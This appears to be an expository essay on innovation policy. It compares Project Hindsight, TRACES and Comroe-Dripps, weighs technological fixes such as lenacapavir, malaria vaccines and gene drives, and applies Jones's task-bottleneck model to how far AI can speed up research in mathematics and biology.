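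The US Department of Defense studied whether its research had been worthwhile, and its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the full results in *Project Hindsight* (1969). The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, thought earlier defenders of basic research had picked their own examples, so they designed a study of medicine to avoid this. Comroe published the results in *Science* in 1976, after Dripps's death.

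| Study | What they traced | What they counted | How far back | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapons and other military systems | 710 new ideas, each with its first test | 1945 | 0.3% came from undirected basic research |
| TRACES | 5 civilian inventions | About 340 key steps in research and development | 19th century | 70% came from research with no practical mission |
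| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | 529 scientific articles | No fixed limit | 41% did not have a clinical aim |

For Project Hindsight, teams of military scientists and engineers compared each system with the one it replaced, looking for new parts and methods. They then interviewed people to trace each of these back to whoever first had the idea. Most systems contained 100 to 150 contributions that were new since 1945, and the teams had time to study only some of them. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported in 1967 that of the 710 contributions the teams traced, 91 per cent were technology and 9 per cent were science. Most of the science was also aimed at a military need. Only two contributions, or 0.3 per cent, came from research with no such aim.

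The project also found that before work began on the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo plane, engineers had wrongly assured officials that the necessary knowledge was already available. About 41 per cent of the new ideas in Lance came after its development had started. The project's explanation was that engineers extrapolate from experience and have to extrapolate further for more advanced systems.

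TRACES worked backwards through the research that led to five inventions: the magnetic materials called ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and a method of studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. For ferrites, which early computers used as memory, it began with work on crystals in 1895. Research without a practical goal was most common 20 to 30 years before an invention.

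Comroe and Dripps asked doctors to choose the advances since 1945 that had helped their patients most. Open-heart surgery came first on almost every list. Comroe and Dripps then worked with consultants to identify what doctors had needed to know for each advance, and found 25 bodies of knowledge for open-heart surgery alone. The surgeon John Gibbon began work on a heart-lung machine in 1934, the year pure heparin became available. Heparin keeps blood from clotting, and without something like it even a perfect pump would have failed. The engineering took another 19 years, until Gibbon first used the machine successfully on a patient in 1953.

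### Why the counts disagree

The usual explanation is that Project Hindsight did not go back far enough. Its final report gives some support for this. Discoveries from basic research aimed at a particular problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some from undirected research took 20 or more, so a study that starts in 1945 will miss many of the slower ones.

The timing in TRACES makes it possible to check how much this matters. Out of 100 events, about 70 were research with no mission, 20 were research with one, and 10 were development. Twenty years before the inventions, 70 per cent of the non-mission events and 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones had already happened. If the researchers had ignored everything earlier, and all the development came later, they would have counted

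70 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.62 + 10 ≈ 43

events. Of these, 21 would have been non-mission research, or just under half. With a ten-year limit the share would have been about 37 per cent. So a shorter period lowers the figure a good deal, but it comes nowhere near 0.3 per cent.

The rest of the gap must come from what the researchers studied and how they classified it. A new missile improves on an old one, so comparing the two will reveal better fuel, better electronics and lighter metal, but not the laws of motion, because the old missile relied on those too. A video recorder had no close predecessor, so more of the science behind it counts as new. In TRACES, a separate team also classified the events for each invention, without very detailed rules. A basic study could easily seem to have had no mission once people had forgotten why somebody paid for it.

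A simple count also gives every event the same weight. Project Hindsight counted the invention of the transistor, which transformed electronics, as one event, the same as a minor improvement to one missile. The project's staff doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without any knowledge of quantum physics, and they warned against using their figures to judge the value of all existing science.

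Comroe and Dripps used yet another definition. They reported that 62 per cent of the key articles described basic research, but they counted research as basic if it looked for the mechanism behind an effect, even when the researchers were studying patients in order to treat them. Since only 41 per cent of the articles had no clinical aim, at least

62 − 41 = 21 per cent

must have been both basic and clinical. Under Project Hindsight's definitions, those articles would have counted as directed research.

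Other researchers have not been able to confirm the medical figures. In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the original method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then used publication databases to trace the research behind five advances, and classed only 2 to 21 per cent of it as basic, compared with 62 per cent in the original study. They warned that their own method also had serious limitations.

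The funders may also have influenced the results. The Department of Defense wanted better weapons, and its study found that research aimed at weapons worked best. The National Science Foundation's study found that the kind of research it funds was the foundation of the innovations examined. Comroe and Dripps admitted to a strong personal conviction that basic research matters. This doesn't prove bias, but researchers had to make many judgements about what counted, and each group's judgements led to an answer it would have welcomed.

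The studies also addressed different questions. Nearly every technology depends on old discoveries, which researchers will find if they go back far enough. Comroe and Dripps traced the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752. That is a good reason to keep paying for basic research. But someone deciding what to do about a problem today already has Franklin's discovery and needs to know what is still missing. Project Hindsight comes closer to answering that question, though only for problems where an earlier version of the remedy already exists. It is little help with Alzheimer's disease, for which there is not much to improve on.

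### Inventions that could have come much earlier

Some technologies came late even though no discovery was missing. For centuries European weavers passed a shuttle of thread through the loom by hand, and cloth wider than a person's reach needed two weavers. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which ran on small wheels along a track and crossed the loom when the weaver pulled a cord. One person could now weave wide cloth, and weaving became much faster.

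The historian Anton Howes uses Kay's flying shuttle as an example because it needed no new science and hardly any new materials. It was mostly wood and string. Weavers had used similar looms since the Middle Ages, so somebody could have built it centuries earlier. Howes argues that nobody did because most people never think of improving the things around them, even those they use every day.

There may have been other reasons. Before the spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s, it took several spinners to supply one weaver with yarn, so a faster loom was less useful than it seems now. Manufacturers also copied Kay's shuttle and refused to pay him, which probably discouraged other inventors. Perhaps someone did invent the shuttle earlier, but no one recorded it.

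Chatterjee's cholera drink is a similar case in medicine, because people could have mixed it centuries before anyone knew about glucose transport. These cases are better evidence than CRISPR for Amodei's claim that scientists could often have made discoveries sooner. But historians notice the flying shuttle because it worked. They have no list of the simple ideas that people tried and found useless, so nobody knows how many good ones remain.

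### What the famous cases leave out

Throughout this history, people remember a breakthrough and usually one or two names, and forget the small improvements that made it useful. Haber and Bosch both won Nobel Prizes, but few people have heard of Le Rossignol, who built much of Haber's high-pressure equipment, or of Mittasch, whose team tested thousands of catalysts. The cardiologist W. Bruce Fye, who wrote about American heart medicine, quotes Comroe and Dripps as saying that one man usually gets credit for the work of "scores or hundreds of competent scientists."

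Small improvements can add up to more than the original invention. In a 1965 book, the economist Samuel Hollander studied why the cost of making rayon, an artificial fibre, had fallen at factories owned by the American company DuPont. Minor technical changes accounted for well over half of the fall at most of the factories. Factory engineers made many of these changes, which histories of great inventions don't mention. This is evidence that people underrate improvements, but it doesn't show that breakthroughs are unnecessary, because rayon had to exist before anyone could make it cheaper.

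Comroe and Dripps asked doctors to vote, which kept the researchers from choosing their own favourite examples, but the doctors could still choose famous ones. Few people would vote for better pill reminders over something as dramatic as open-heart surgery.

All three studies also started from successes and worked backwards, so they could not show how often each kind of research succeeds. Suppose that historians trace a set of inventions to 100 pieces of research, and 70 of them had no practical aim. Research without a practical aim seems to be the best bet. But if scientists carried out 7,000 projects of that kind and only 600 with a practical aim, the success rates were

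70 ÷ 7,000 = 1 per cent and 30 ÷ 600 = 5 per cent.

With different totals the result could just as easily go the other way, and nobody counted the projects that led nowhere.

Campaigns to carry out known solutions can also fail, although people who think execution is what matters like to cite smallpox and guinea worm. In 1955 WHO set out to eradicate malaria with existing tools, mainly the insecticide DDT and the drug chloroquine. The campaign freed many countries from the disease. Sri Lanka got down to 17 cases in 1963 and stopped most of its spraying, but by 1969 it had more than half a million cases a year. WHO gave up on worldwide eradication that year. Money and patience had run short, but mosquitoes were also becoming resistant to DDT and the parasite to chloroquine, so later campaigns needed new insecticides and drugs as well as better organisation.

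## Whether a new invention can make up for poor delivery

Woolf and Johnson's break-even formula assumes that a new drug will reach the same share of patients as the old one. But some inventions reach more people because they are easier to deliver, as the freeze-dried smallpox vaccine was. In those cases, a discovery improves execution, so the two are not entirely separate alternatives.

The American physicist Alvin Weinberg wanted governments to look for inventions that could make up for poor delivery. Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). The term means an invention that removes a social problem without first changing how people or institutions behave.

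### Weinberg's case for the technological fix

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems exist because many people behave in ways that harm society. Solving one means persuading them all to act differently, which is slow and often fails. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the work was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore wanted inventions that reduce how many people have to change their behaviour, or how often.

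His best example was the intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive fitted by a health worker. A woman has to agree to it only once, rather than remember a pill every day. Weinberg thought that experience in India already showed how much easier this was. Indian health workers fitted about 900,000 IUDs in the year after his article, but only about half as many two years later. Women still needed clinics they could trust. Many had heavy bleeding, clinics gave them little help afterwards, and frightening rumours spread.

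Weinberg also expected huge nuclear plants to turn seawater into fresh water on many dry coasts within 10 to 20 years. Desalination did spread, but mostly without nuclear power. He suggested that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a fix for war, though he called the resulting peace "terribly fragile". He conceded that technology would never replace social reform, but thought it gave reformers more options and, above all, more time.

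### Three rules for recognising a fix

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy and the economics of innovation, proposed three rules in *Nature* in 2008 for telling which problems will yield to a technological fix. In brief:

1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by clear measures that few would dispute.
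3. Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

In *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill summarises a comparison between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. According to that summary, researchers have studied both extensively, but their work has improved vaccination much more.

Vaccination satisfies all three rules. A good vaccine produces immunity in much the same way whichever nurse gives it. Doctors can count how many children fall ill. And each new vaccine builds on methods that already work.

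How well a reading method works depends heavily on the teacher, the class and the child's home. Educators also disagree about how to teach reading and what to test. A method that works in one school may fail in another, much as Kenya's contract-teacher scheme failed when the government ran it.

From 2015, Kenya's government gave public primary schools standard textbooks and detailed lesson plans, and young children's reading improved. The programme, called Tusome, tried to create the technical core that reading lacked. But it also relied on coaches who visited classrooms, so it still needed a working school system.

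Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) suggest using the rules to screen technologies, as one step in a wider policymaking process. That seems right, because the rules help predict whether an invention will work for the people who receive it, but not whether anyone will pay for it or deliver it.

### A single-dose malaria vaccine and gene drives

Amodei expects AI's medical advances to reach poor countries partly because of two technological fixes. One is a malaria vaccine that people need only once. The other is a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads by itself through wild mosquitoes, so nobody has to treat millions of people one by one.

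About two dozen African countries now give children a malaria vaccine, but both approved vaccines take four doses. Suppose that 80 per cent of children turn up for each visit, and that missing one visit makes a child no more likely to miss another. The share who get all four doses is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent.

A single-dose vaccine would protect 80 per cent of children with the same clinics and parents. In practice, its advantage over a multi-dose vaccine would be smaller, because children who miss one visit tend to miss others.

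No single-dose malaria vaccine is in use yet. In a small Dutch trial published in 2025, researchers let mosquitoes carrying weakened parasites bite volunteers 50 times in one session. Nine of the ten volunteers were protected when researchers exposed them to malaria six weeks later. Mosquito bites would not be practical for a national campaign, and a related injectable vaccine has to stay frozen in liquid nitrogen. A single-dose vaccine with that requirement would remove the need for repeat visits but make storage harder.

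Gene drives would avoid visits altogether. An animal normally passes on each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself over the other version, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Suppose released mosquitoes bring the drive to 1 per cent of the gene copies in a population. With a perfect drive, a mosquito can pass on the old version only if it inherited that version from both parents, so the old version's share is squared in each generation. After nine generations it is

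0.99⁵¹² ≈ 0.6 per cent,

whereas an ordinary gene with no effect on survival would have stayed at about 1 per cent. Real drives spread less perfectly, especially if they are meant to make females sterile. Even so, a drive developed at Imperial College London wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations in 2018.

Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes in the wild. In August 2025 a research project called Target Malaria released genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso, as a step towards using one. The government shut the project down within days.

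Gene drives therefore fit Weinberg's argument very well, but they also show its weakness. They replace millions of individual decisions with a few political ones, any one of which can stop the whole project. Because mosquitoes cross borders, these decisions also affect neighbouring countries.

### What lenacapavir changed

The best recent test of a technological fix is lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months. Its maker, the American company Gilead Sciences, tested it against daily pills that also prevent infection. Drugs taken to prevent HIV are called pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP.

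The first large trial, called PURPOSE 1, took place among young women in South Africa and Uganda:

| Treatment | Women | New HIV infections |
|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir, twice a year | 2,134 | 0 |
| Older daily pill | 1,068 | 16 |
| Newer daily pill | 2,136 | 39 |

The older pill works very well for people who take it every day, but most of the women did not. They caught HIV at a rate not clearly lower than the 2.4 per cent or so a year that researchers would have expected without any drug. The injection's main advantage was that they did not have to remember to take it every day.

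In PURPOSE 2, which tested lenacapavir mostly among gay and bisexual men, 2 of 2,179 people on the injection became infected with HIV. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *African countries are ramping up HIV prevention by building on existing breakthroughs* (2026) gives its efficacy in that trial as 99.9 per cent, but this is the share of people who stayed uninfected. Among people on the daily pill, that share was 99.2 per cent. Lenacapavir's efficacy was still excellent, at 96 per cent compared with the infection rate expected without PrEP.

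In Sarewitz and Nelson's terms, the injection contains more of the cause and effect than the pill does, because less depends on the user. But it removes only some of the problems of delivery:

| What has to go right | Daily pill | Lenacapavir |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the drug | Every day | Two visits a year, plus tablets on the first two days |
| Keeping it private | Pills at home for someone to find | Almost nothing at home |
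| HIV tests | Still needed | Still needed |
| Trained staff | To test and prescribe | To test, prescribe and inject |
| Finding people at risk | Still needed | Still needed |
| Money and legal supply | Still needed | Still needed |

Even giving the injection takes some learning. A South African nurse with 26 years' experience found the needle unfamiliar and the liquid unusually thick, and practised with cooking oil, according to allAfrica's *How Nurses Are Learning to Administer the New HIV Prevention Injection* (2026).

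A simple calculation shows how much an easier drug can do. Suppose that health workers offer PrEP to half the people who need it, half of those accept, and 30 per cent of those who accept stay protected. Coverage is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5 per cent.

If an injection raises the last number to 80 per cent, coverage rises to 20 per cent, even if the health service doesn't improve. If budget cuts then halve the number of people who are offered the drug, coverage falls to 10 per cent. That is still higher than before the injection, but the cuts have cancelled most of the gain. If nobody is offered the drug, coverage is zero, however good the drug is.

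### Lenacapavir's price and roll-out

Gilead's HIV prevention drug has an American list price of about $28,000 per person a year. Generic versions will cost poorer countries about $40 per person a year from 2027, roughly the same as daily pills. ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026) reports that six manufacturers have royalty-free licences from Gilead and that the generic will eventually be available in 120 countries. The licences don't cover Brazil, even though it took part in the drug's trials. UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) reports that Brazil is considering a compulsory licence, which would let another company make the drug without Gilead's permission.

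Lenacapavir has reached Africa quickly by historical standards. Eswatini received its first doses in November 2025, five months after American regulators approved the drug for HIV prevention, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. The first generic doses arrived in Zambia a year later, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). In the late 1990s and early 2000s, 12 million Africans died waiting for HIV treatments that doctors were already using in rich countries, according to UNAIDS (2024).

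Much of this improvement came from better institutions. The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, was created in 2002. *Lenacapavir*, published by CIFF, a charity that supports the roll-out, credits the Fund's existing network with getting the drug into national programmes quickly. Donors had also learned to negotiate licences and guarantee orders early. An equally good injection would probably have spread far more slowly in 1998.

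The number of people receiving lenacapavir is still small. By the end of March 2026 about 6,000 people in five African countries were on it. In May CHAI (2026), a health charity, projected that more than 600,000 people in ten countries would start during the year, but by November about 189,000 had. Low demand does not seem to explain the shortfall, since Unitaid, a global health agency, says that demand far exceeds supply. The Global Fund and its partners aim to reach 3 million people by the end of 2028, while UNAIDS estimates that 20 million need PrEP.

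### What the aid cuts did

International funding for HIV fell from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 80 per cent of prevention money had come from abroad. Governments mostly protected treatment, and the number of people receiving it kept rising. But the number of people using any form of PrEP fell by 38 per cent in a year across 62 countries, according to UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026). If those countries had even a million users in 2024, the fall would be about 380,000, twice the number of people who had started lenacapavir by November 2026.

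New infections nevertheless fell to 1.2 million in 2025, among the lowest figures in more than 30 years. UNAIDS warns that the full effect of the cuts cannot yet be measured.

The drug itself is no longer the main expense. At $40 each, supplying 20 million people would cost

20 million × $40 = $800 million a year,

about half of what HIV programmes lost in aid in 2025. That leaves out nurses, tests and transport, and some of those people live in countries that will pay more.

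The harder task is to find the people most likely to catch HIV. The generic drug needed to prevent one infection costs about $1,700 among people whose risk is 2.4 per cent a year, as in PURPOSE 1, and about $20,000 among people whose risk is 0.2 per cent. Sex workers face about 17 times the average adult risk and gay men about 18 times, but 168 countries criminalise sex work in some form and 66 criminalise gay sex. Many people in these groups avoid public clinics and rely on local organisations instead.

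Those organisations have suffered badly from the cuts. In a survey of 79 of them in 47 countries, services for gay men had fallen by 85 per cent and services for sex workers by 82 per cent. These figures may overstate the damage, because the worst-hit groups may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the cuts reduced the work that an easier-to-use drug is least able to replace.

The early users are mostly people whom clinics already see. By 7 September, 55,123 South Africans had started lenacapavir, and 71 per cent were female, mostly pregnant women and breastfeeding mothers, according to allAfrica's *Over 55,000 People Initiated On Groundbreaking Lenacapavir* (2026). Many of them face a real risk of HIV, and protecting them also protects their babies. But pregnant women already visit clinics, unlike teenagers who hide their relationships from their families. Kenya's programme has tried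 to reach people outside clinics through drop-in centres and outreach workers from the same communities, and more than 4,000 people from high-risk groups have started the injection there.

### When a discovery makes a known solution urgent

A discovery can also create more work for the people who put known solutions into practice. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They had told the US government first and did not name the algorithms publicly. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards.

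Those newer standards were already a known solution. The US standards agency, NIST, published the first of them in August 2024 because powerful quantum computers may one day break the older algorithms. Major web browsers already use one of the new standards. Most of the remaining work is execution. Organisations have to find every program and device that relies on the older algorithms, update what they can and replace the rest. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can rely on it.

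The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding when this is urgent. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to switch, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old method. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose that a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch will take 4, and attackers will need 15 years to break the old method. The hospital has a year to spare. If a discovery cuts the 15 years to 9, the last records sent under the old method will be exposed for 5 years. The hospital cannot undo the discovery or make its records less sensitive, so it has to switch faster.

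Warnings have not always been enough to get a known flaw fixed. In 2004 Chinese researchers showed how to defeat MD5, a widely used method of checking that a file is genuine. Eight years later, investigators found that spy software called Flame had used weaknesses in MD5 to pass as a Microsoft update.

The early response in 2026 was faster. On 2 December, three days before the companies' public announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported that month. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines to the first half of 2027. The discovery gave officials a stronger reason to act because it made delay more dangerous, though it did not make the switch any cheaper. It is too early to know whether ordinary companies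 and hospitals will follow.

The newer standards may not stay safe forever either. In late November Anthropic published a separate attack on some related mathematics. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack does not break the standards and advised organisations to keep switching to them, but it expects the attack to improve. Organisations would therefore benefit from systems that let them easily replace an algorithm again.

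### Whether fixes treat only symptoms

Critics say that technological fixes treat symptoms rather than causes, and draw money and attention away from harder reforms. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, points out that faith in fixes can also discourage people from examining their side effects and politics. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, ask whether new technology in an unequal society tends to benefit mainly the rich and powerful.

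Lenacapavir partly supports the critics' case, because it does nothing about the poverty, violence or laws that put people at risk of HIV, and the people it reaches first are often the easiest to reach. But it is weak evidence that technical fixes divert money. Total foreign aid fell by 23 per cent in 2025, and donors did not make those cuts to pay for lenacapavir.

Defenders of technological fixes reply that treating symptoms can be very valuable. *Technological Fix*, by Newberry, says the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued for doing so in a 1968 article. For example, methadone, a drug that doctors give to people addicted to heroin, does not remove whatever led them to heroin, but studies have found that patients die at about a third of the rate while taking it as they do when off it. Some of that difference may arise because people who stay in treatment were doing better anyway, but few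 people would tell patients to go without treatment until social conditions improve.

However, relief from a problem can weaken the pressure for reform. If wealthy families buy generators, they have less reason to demand a reliable power company. This depends on who gets the fix. A vaccine given to every child, for example, doesn't let powerful people escape a problem that others still face.

An invention can sometimes replace a failing institution. Around 2000, sub-Saharan Africa had fewer than two telephone landlines for every 100 people, and state telephone companies often kept customers waiting for years. Mobile networks did not need a wire to every house, and with prepaid credit, companies did not have to send bills or trust customers to pay them. Twenty years later there were more than 80 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, though many people had more than one. Amodei notes that this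 happened through markets, without charity. But governments still had to license the new companies, and customers could pay for their own calls. A poor teenager at risk of HIV usually cannot pay for a preventive injection. Cheap solar panels have not yet spread electricity as widely as mobile networks spread telephone service.

### How to test whether inventions replace institutions

Researchers could test whether a new invention makes up for poor delivery by comparing how coverage changes in well-run and badly run places when an easier remedy arrives. Suppose that 40 per cent of people at risk are protected in a well-run district and 10 per cent in a badly run one. If a new injection raises those figures to 55 and 45 per cent, it has made up for much of the poor delivery. If it raises them to 70 and 12 per cent, it still depends on well-run institutions.

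For lenacapavir, health ministries could choose by lottery which clinics offer the injection first, and track results for everyone at risk nearby, including people who never visit a clinic. They would have to rate how well each clinic is run before the trial, so that nobody could call a clinic badly run just because the injection failed there. Following people for several years would show whether they come back for later injections. Researchers should also record spending on outreach, condoms and legal aid. If that spending falls in places that get more of the new drug, but not in similar places that get less, the critics are right that the drug diverts money.

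By September, Gauteng, South Africa's richest province, had started more than three times as many people on lenacapavir, relative to its population, as the poorer and more rural Eastern Cape. These early figures look like a widening gap, but the difference may mostly reflect where the programme began, because the government had opened it in only 24 districts, which it had not chosen at random.

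## How much AI speeds up research

Amodei expects AI to bring a century of progress in biology within a decade. Whether this is possible depends on how much research speeds up when AI improves some steps greatly and others not at all. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a simple model to calculate this speedup for any field.

### The Jones model

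Jones treats research as a list of tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for example, scientists must find a mutation that drives the disease, work out the shape of the protein it affects, look for a compound that disrupts that protein, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Machines, which for Jones include microscopes and centrifuges, already do some of the tasks in most fields. In this framework, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

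Jones expresses the strength of these bottlenecks as a number, θ (theta), which determines how the tasks average together. If *r* is the amount that gets done at each task, then

rate of progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ).

When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and brilliance at one task makes up for slowness at another. When θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. Suppose a field has two equally important tasks, both at a level of 1, and one of them becomes infinitely productive. The ordinary average becomes infinite too, but the harmonic mean only reaches

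2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/∞) = 2.

In his main example, Jones sets θ at −1 and assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines, because labour accounts for about two-thirds in American and OECD statistics. A laboratory in this model behaves as if it did its tasks one after another. If it divides its budget well, machine tasks take a third of its time as well as a third of its money.

Now suppose that machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Those tasks then take no time, so a project finishes in two-thirds of the time, or 1.5 times as fast. They also cost nothing, so the laboratory can afford 1.5 times as many researchers, who do the remaining work 1.5 times as fast. In total, progress speeds up by

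1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times.

If machines become only ten times better, the laboratory takes the gain partly as faster machine work and partly as lower spending on machines. The machines' third shrinks by the square root of ten in both time and money, and the speed-up is

1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ √10)² ≈ 1.7 times.

So going from ten times better to infinitely better adds surprisingly little. Much more happens if AI also takes over work that people do now. If infinitely capable AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, people are left with three-quarters of their original two-thirds, and the limit is

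1 ÷ (2/3 × 0.75)² = 4 times.

If it takes over 90 per cent of them, the limit is

1 ÷ (2/3 × 0.1)² = 225 times.

To speed up research tenfold, as Amodei expects for biology, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however capable it was. A "country of geniuses in a data centre" would not achieve that speed-up if most of biologists' work had to be done at a laboratory bench or a bedside.

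These limits may be too generous, because AI won't replace most of the equipment that laboratories buy. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, even infinite improvement at those tasks would make progress just 1.44 times as fast. Jones points out that even this would matter enormously in the long run. It would raise annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, and over 150 years people would become about 47 times as productive instead of about 15 times.

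All of these figures are for the first effect of better AI. Later gains would be smaller if ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

### How firm the value of θ is

The value of −1 comes from a 2019 paper by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who studied teams of scientists and inventors in hundreds of fields. They estimated θ from how a team's results varied with its members. The estimate was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1, so a brilliant colleague only partly makes up for a weak one.

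Jones acknowledges that this study varied people, not machines. A brilliant machine might make up for a slow laboratory either more or less easily than a brilliant colleague makes up for a weak one. Jones also mentions Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that a system's overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. That supports a value of −1 for tasks that must happen in sequence, but researchers can often do something else while they wait.

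Jones's other evidence is that computers have already become almost infinitely better than people at some research tasks. A computer needs a minute for a statistical calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better than they used to. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If such calculations make up 5 per cent of an economist's work, a billionfold improvement would speed economics up by only

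(10⁹)^0.05 ≈ 2.8 times

even if θ were 0. That is certainly not an explosion, so the lack of one cannot tell us whether θ is −1 or 0.

The choice makes little difference for modest improvements in AI and a great deal of difference for extreme ones:

| How AI improves | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times better at present machine tasks | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Infinitely better at present machine tasks | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
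| Also takes over 25% of human tasks | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Also takes over 90% of human tasks | 58 | 225 | 3,375 |

If θ were 0 or more, there would be no limit. The model is therefore a better guide to which fields will speed up most than to how much they will speed up.

### Which fields should speed up most

If AI became infinitely good at everything in a field except a share *x* of the work, such as growing cells or treating patients, then with θ at −1 research in that field could speed up by a factor of at most 1/*x*². In pure mathematics *x* might be 2 per cent, which would allow a speedup of 2,500 times. In drug development it might be 60 per cent, which would allow about 2.8 times. These percentages are guesses, but the ranking doesn't depend on their exact values. Fields that consist almost entirely of thought should speed up most, and those that need many experiments least.

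In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording expects medical research to run into a limit of this kind, because testing a cure requires human volunteers and their number grows slowly.

AI should speed up AI research more than medicine but less than mathematics. AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but companies have a limited number of chips to run them on.

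### Mathematics in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers a broader version of the hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

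The proof has no practical use so far. Mathematicians had worked out many consequences of the hypothesis by assuming it was true, and those results are now certain. But programmers could already rely on it, and hardly anyone expected it to be false.

In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. This result has no practical use yet either, since physicists have calculated with the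 theory for decades without such a proof.

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is closer to something people could use. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying them. With the method that students learn, doubling the width and height of two grids takes 2³ = 8 times as much work. Andreas Maier explained in a November article that OpenAI's AI-generated proof puts the best possible exponent at exactly 9/4, so the work need only grow by

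2^2.25 ≈ 4.8 times.

But an exponent describes only how a method performs on very large grids. The previous record-holding methods were slower than ordinary ones on any grid that would fit in a computer. Unless the new method avoids that problem, its main use will be to let researchers stop looking for an exponent of 2, which many had expected to find.

Mathematics has sped up as the model predicts, but this has not yet changed much outside mathematics. The exception is AI's discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which gave organisations urgent work to do.

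Even within mathematics, people may now be the bottleneck. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof that people could read, but gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have managed to unpack an AI proof from October of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. AI can already do most of the work of finding out which statements are true, but somebody still has to understand the proofs if mathematicians want ideas they can use on other problems.

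Mathematics may also have moved fast because a computer can check a proof, a factor that Jones's model leaves out. This lets AI companies train AI models on millions of problems and reward every correct answer. History and philosophy would be a good test of whether this matters more than not needing experiments. They don't need experiments either, so Jones's model implies that they should speed up about as much as mathematics, but no computer can check their answers.

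### Biology and drug discovery

AI can speed up the search of biological data without speeding up the laboratory work that follows. Anthropic said in September that about 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a possible gene-editing system. Suppose that human researchers would have needed six months for the search, and that learning what the system does takes two years in the laboratory. Using AI for the search then cuts the total from 30 months to about 24, which makes the project about 1.25 times as fast.

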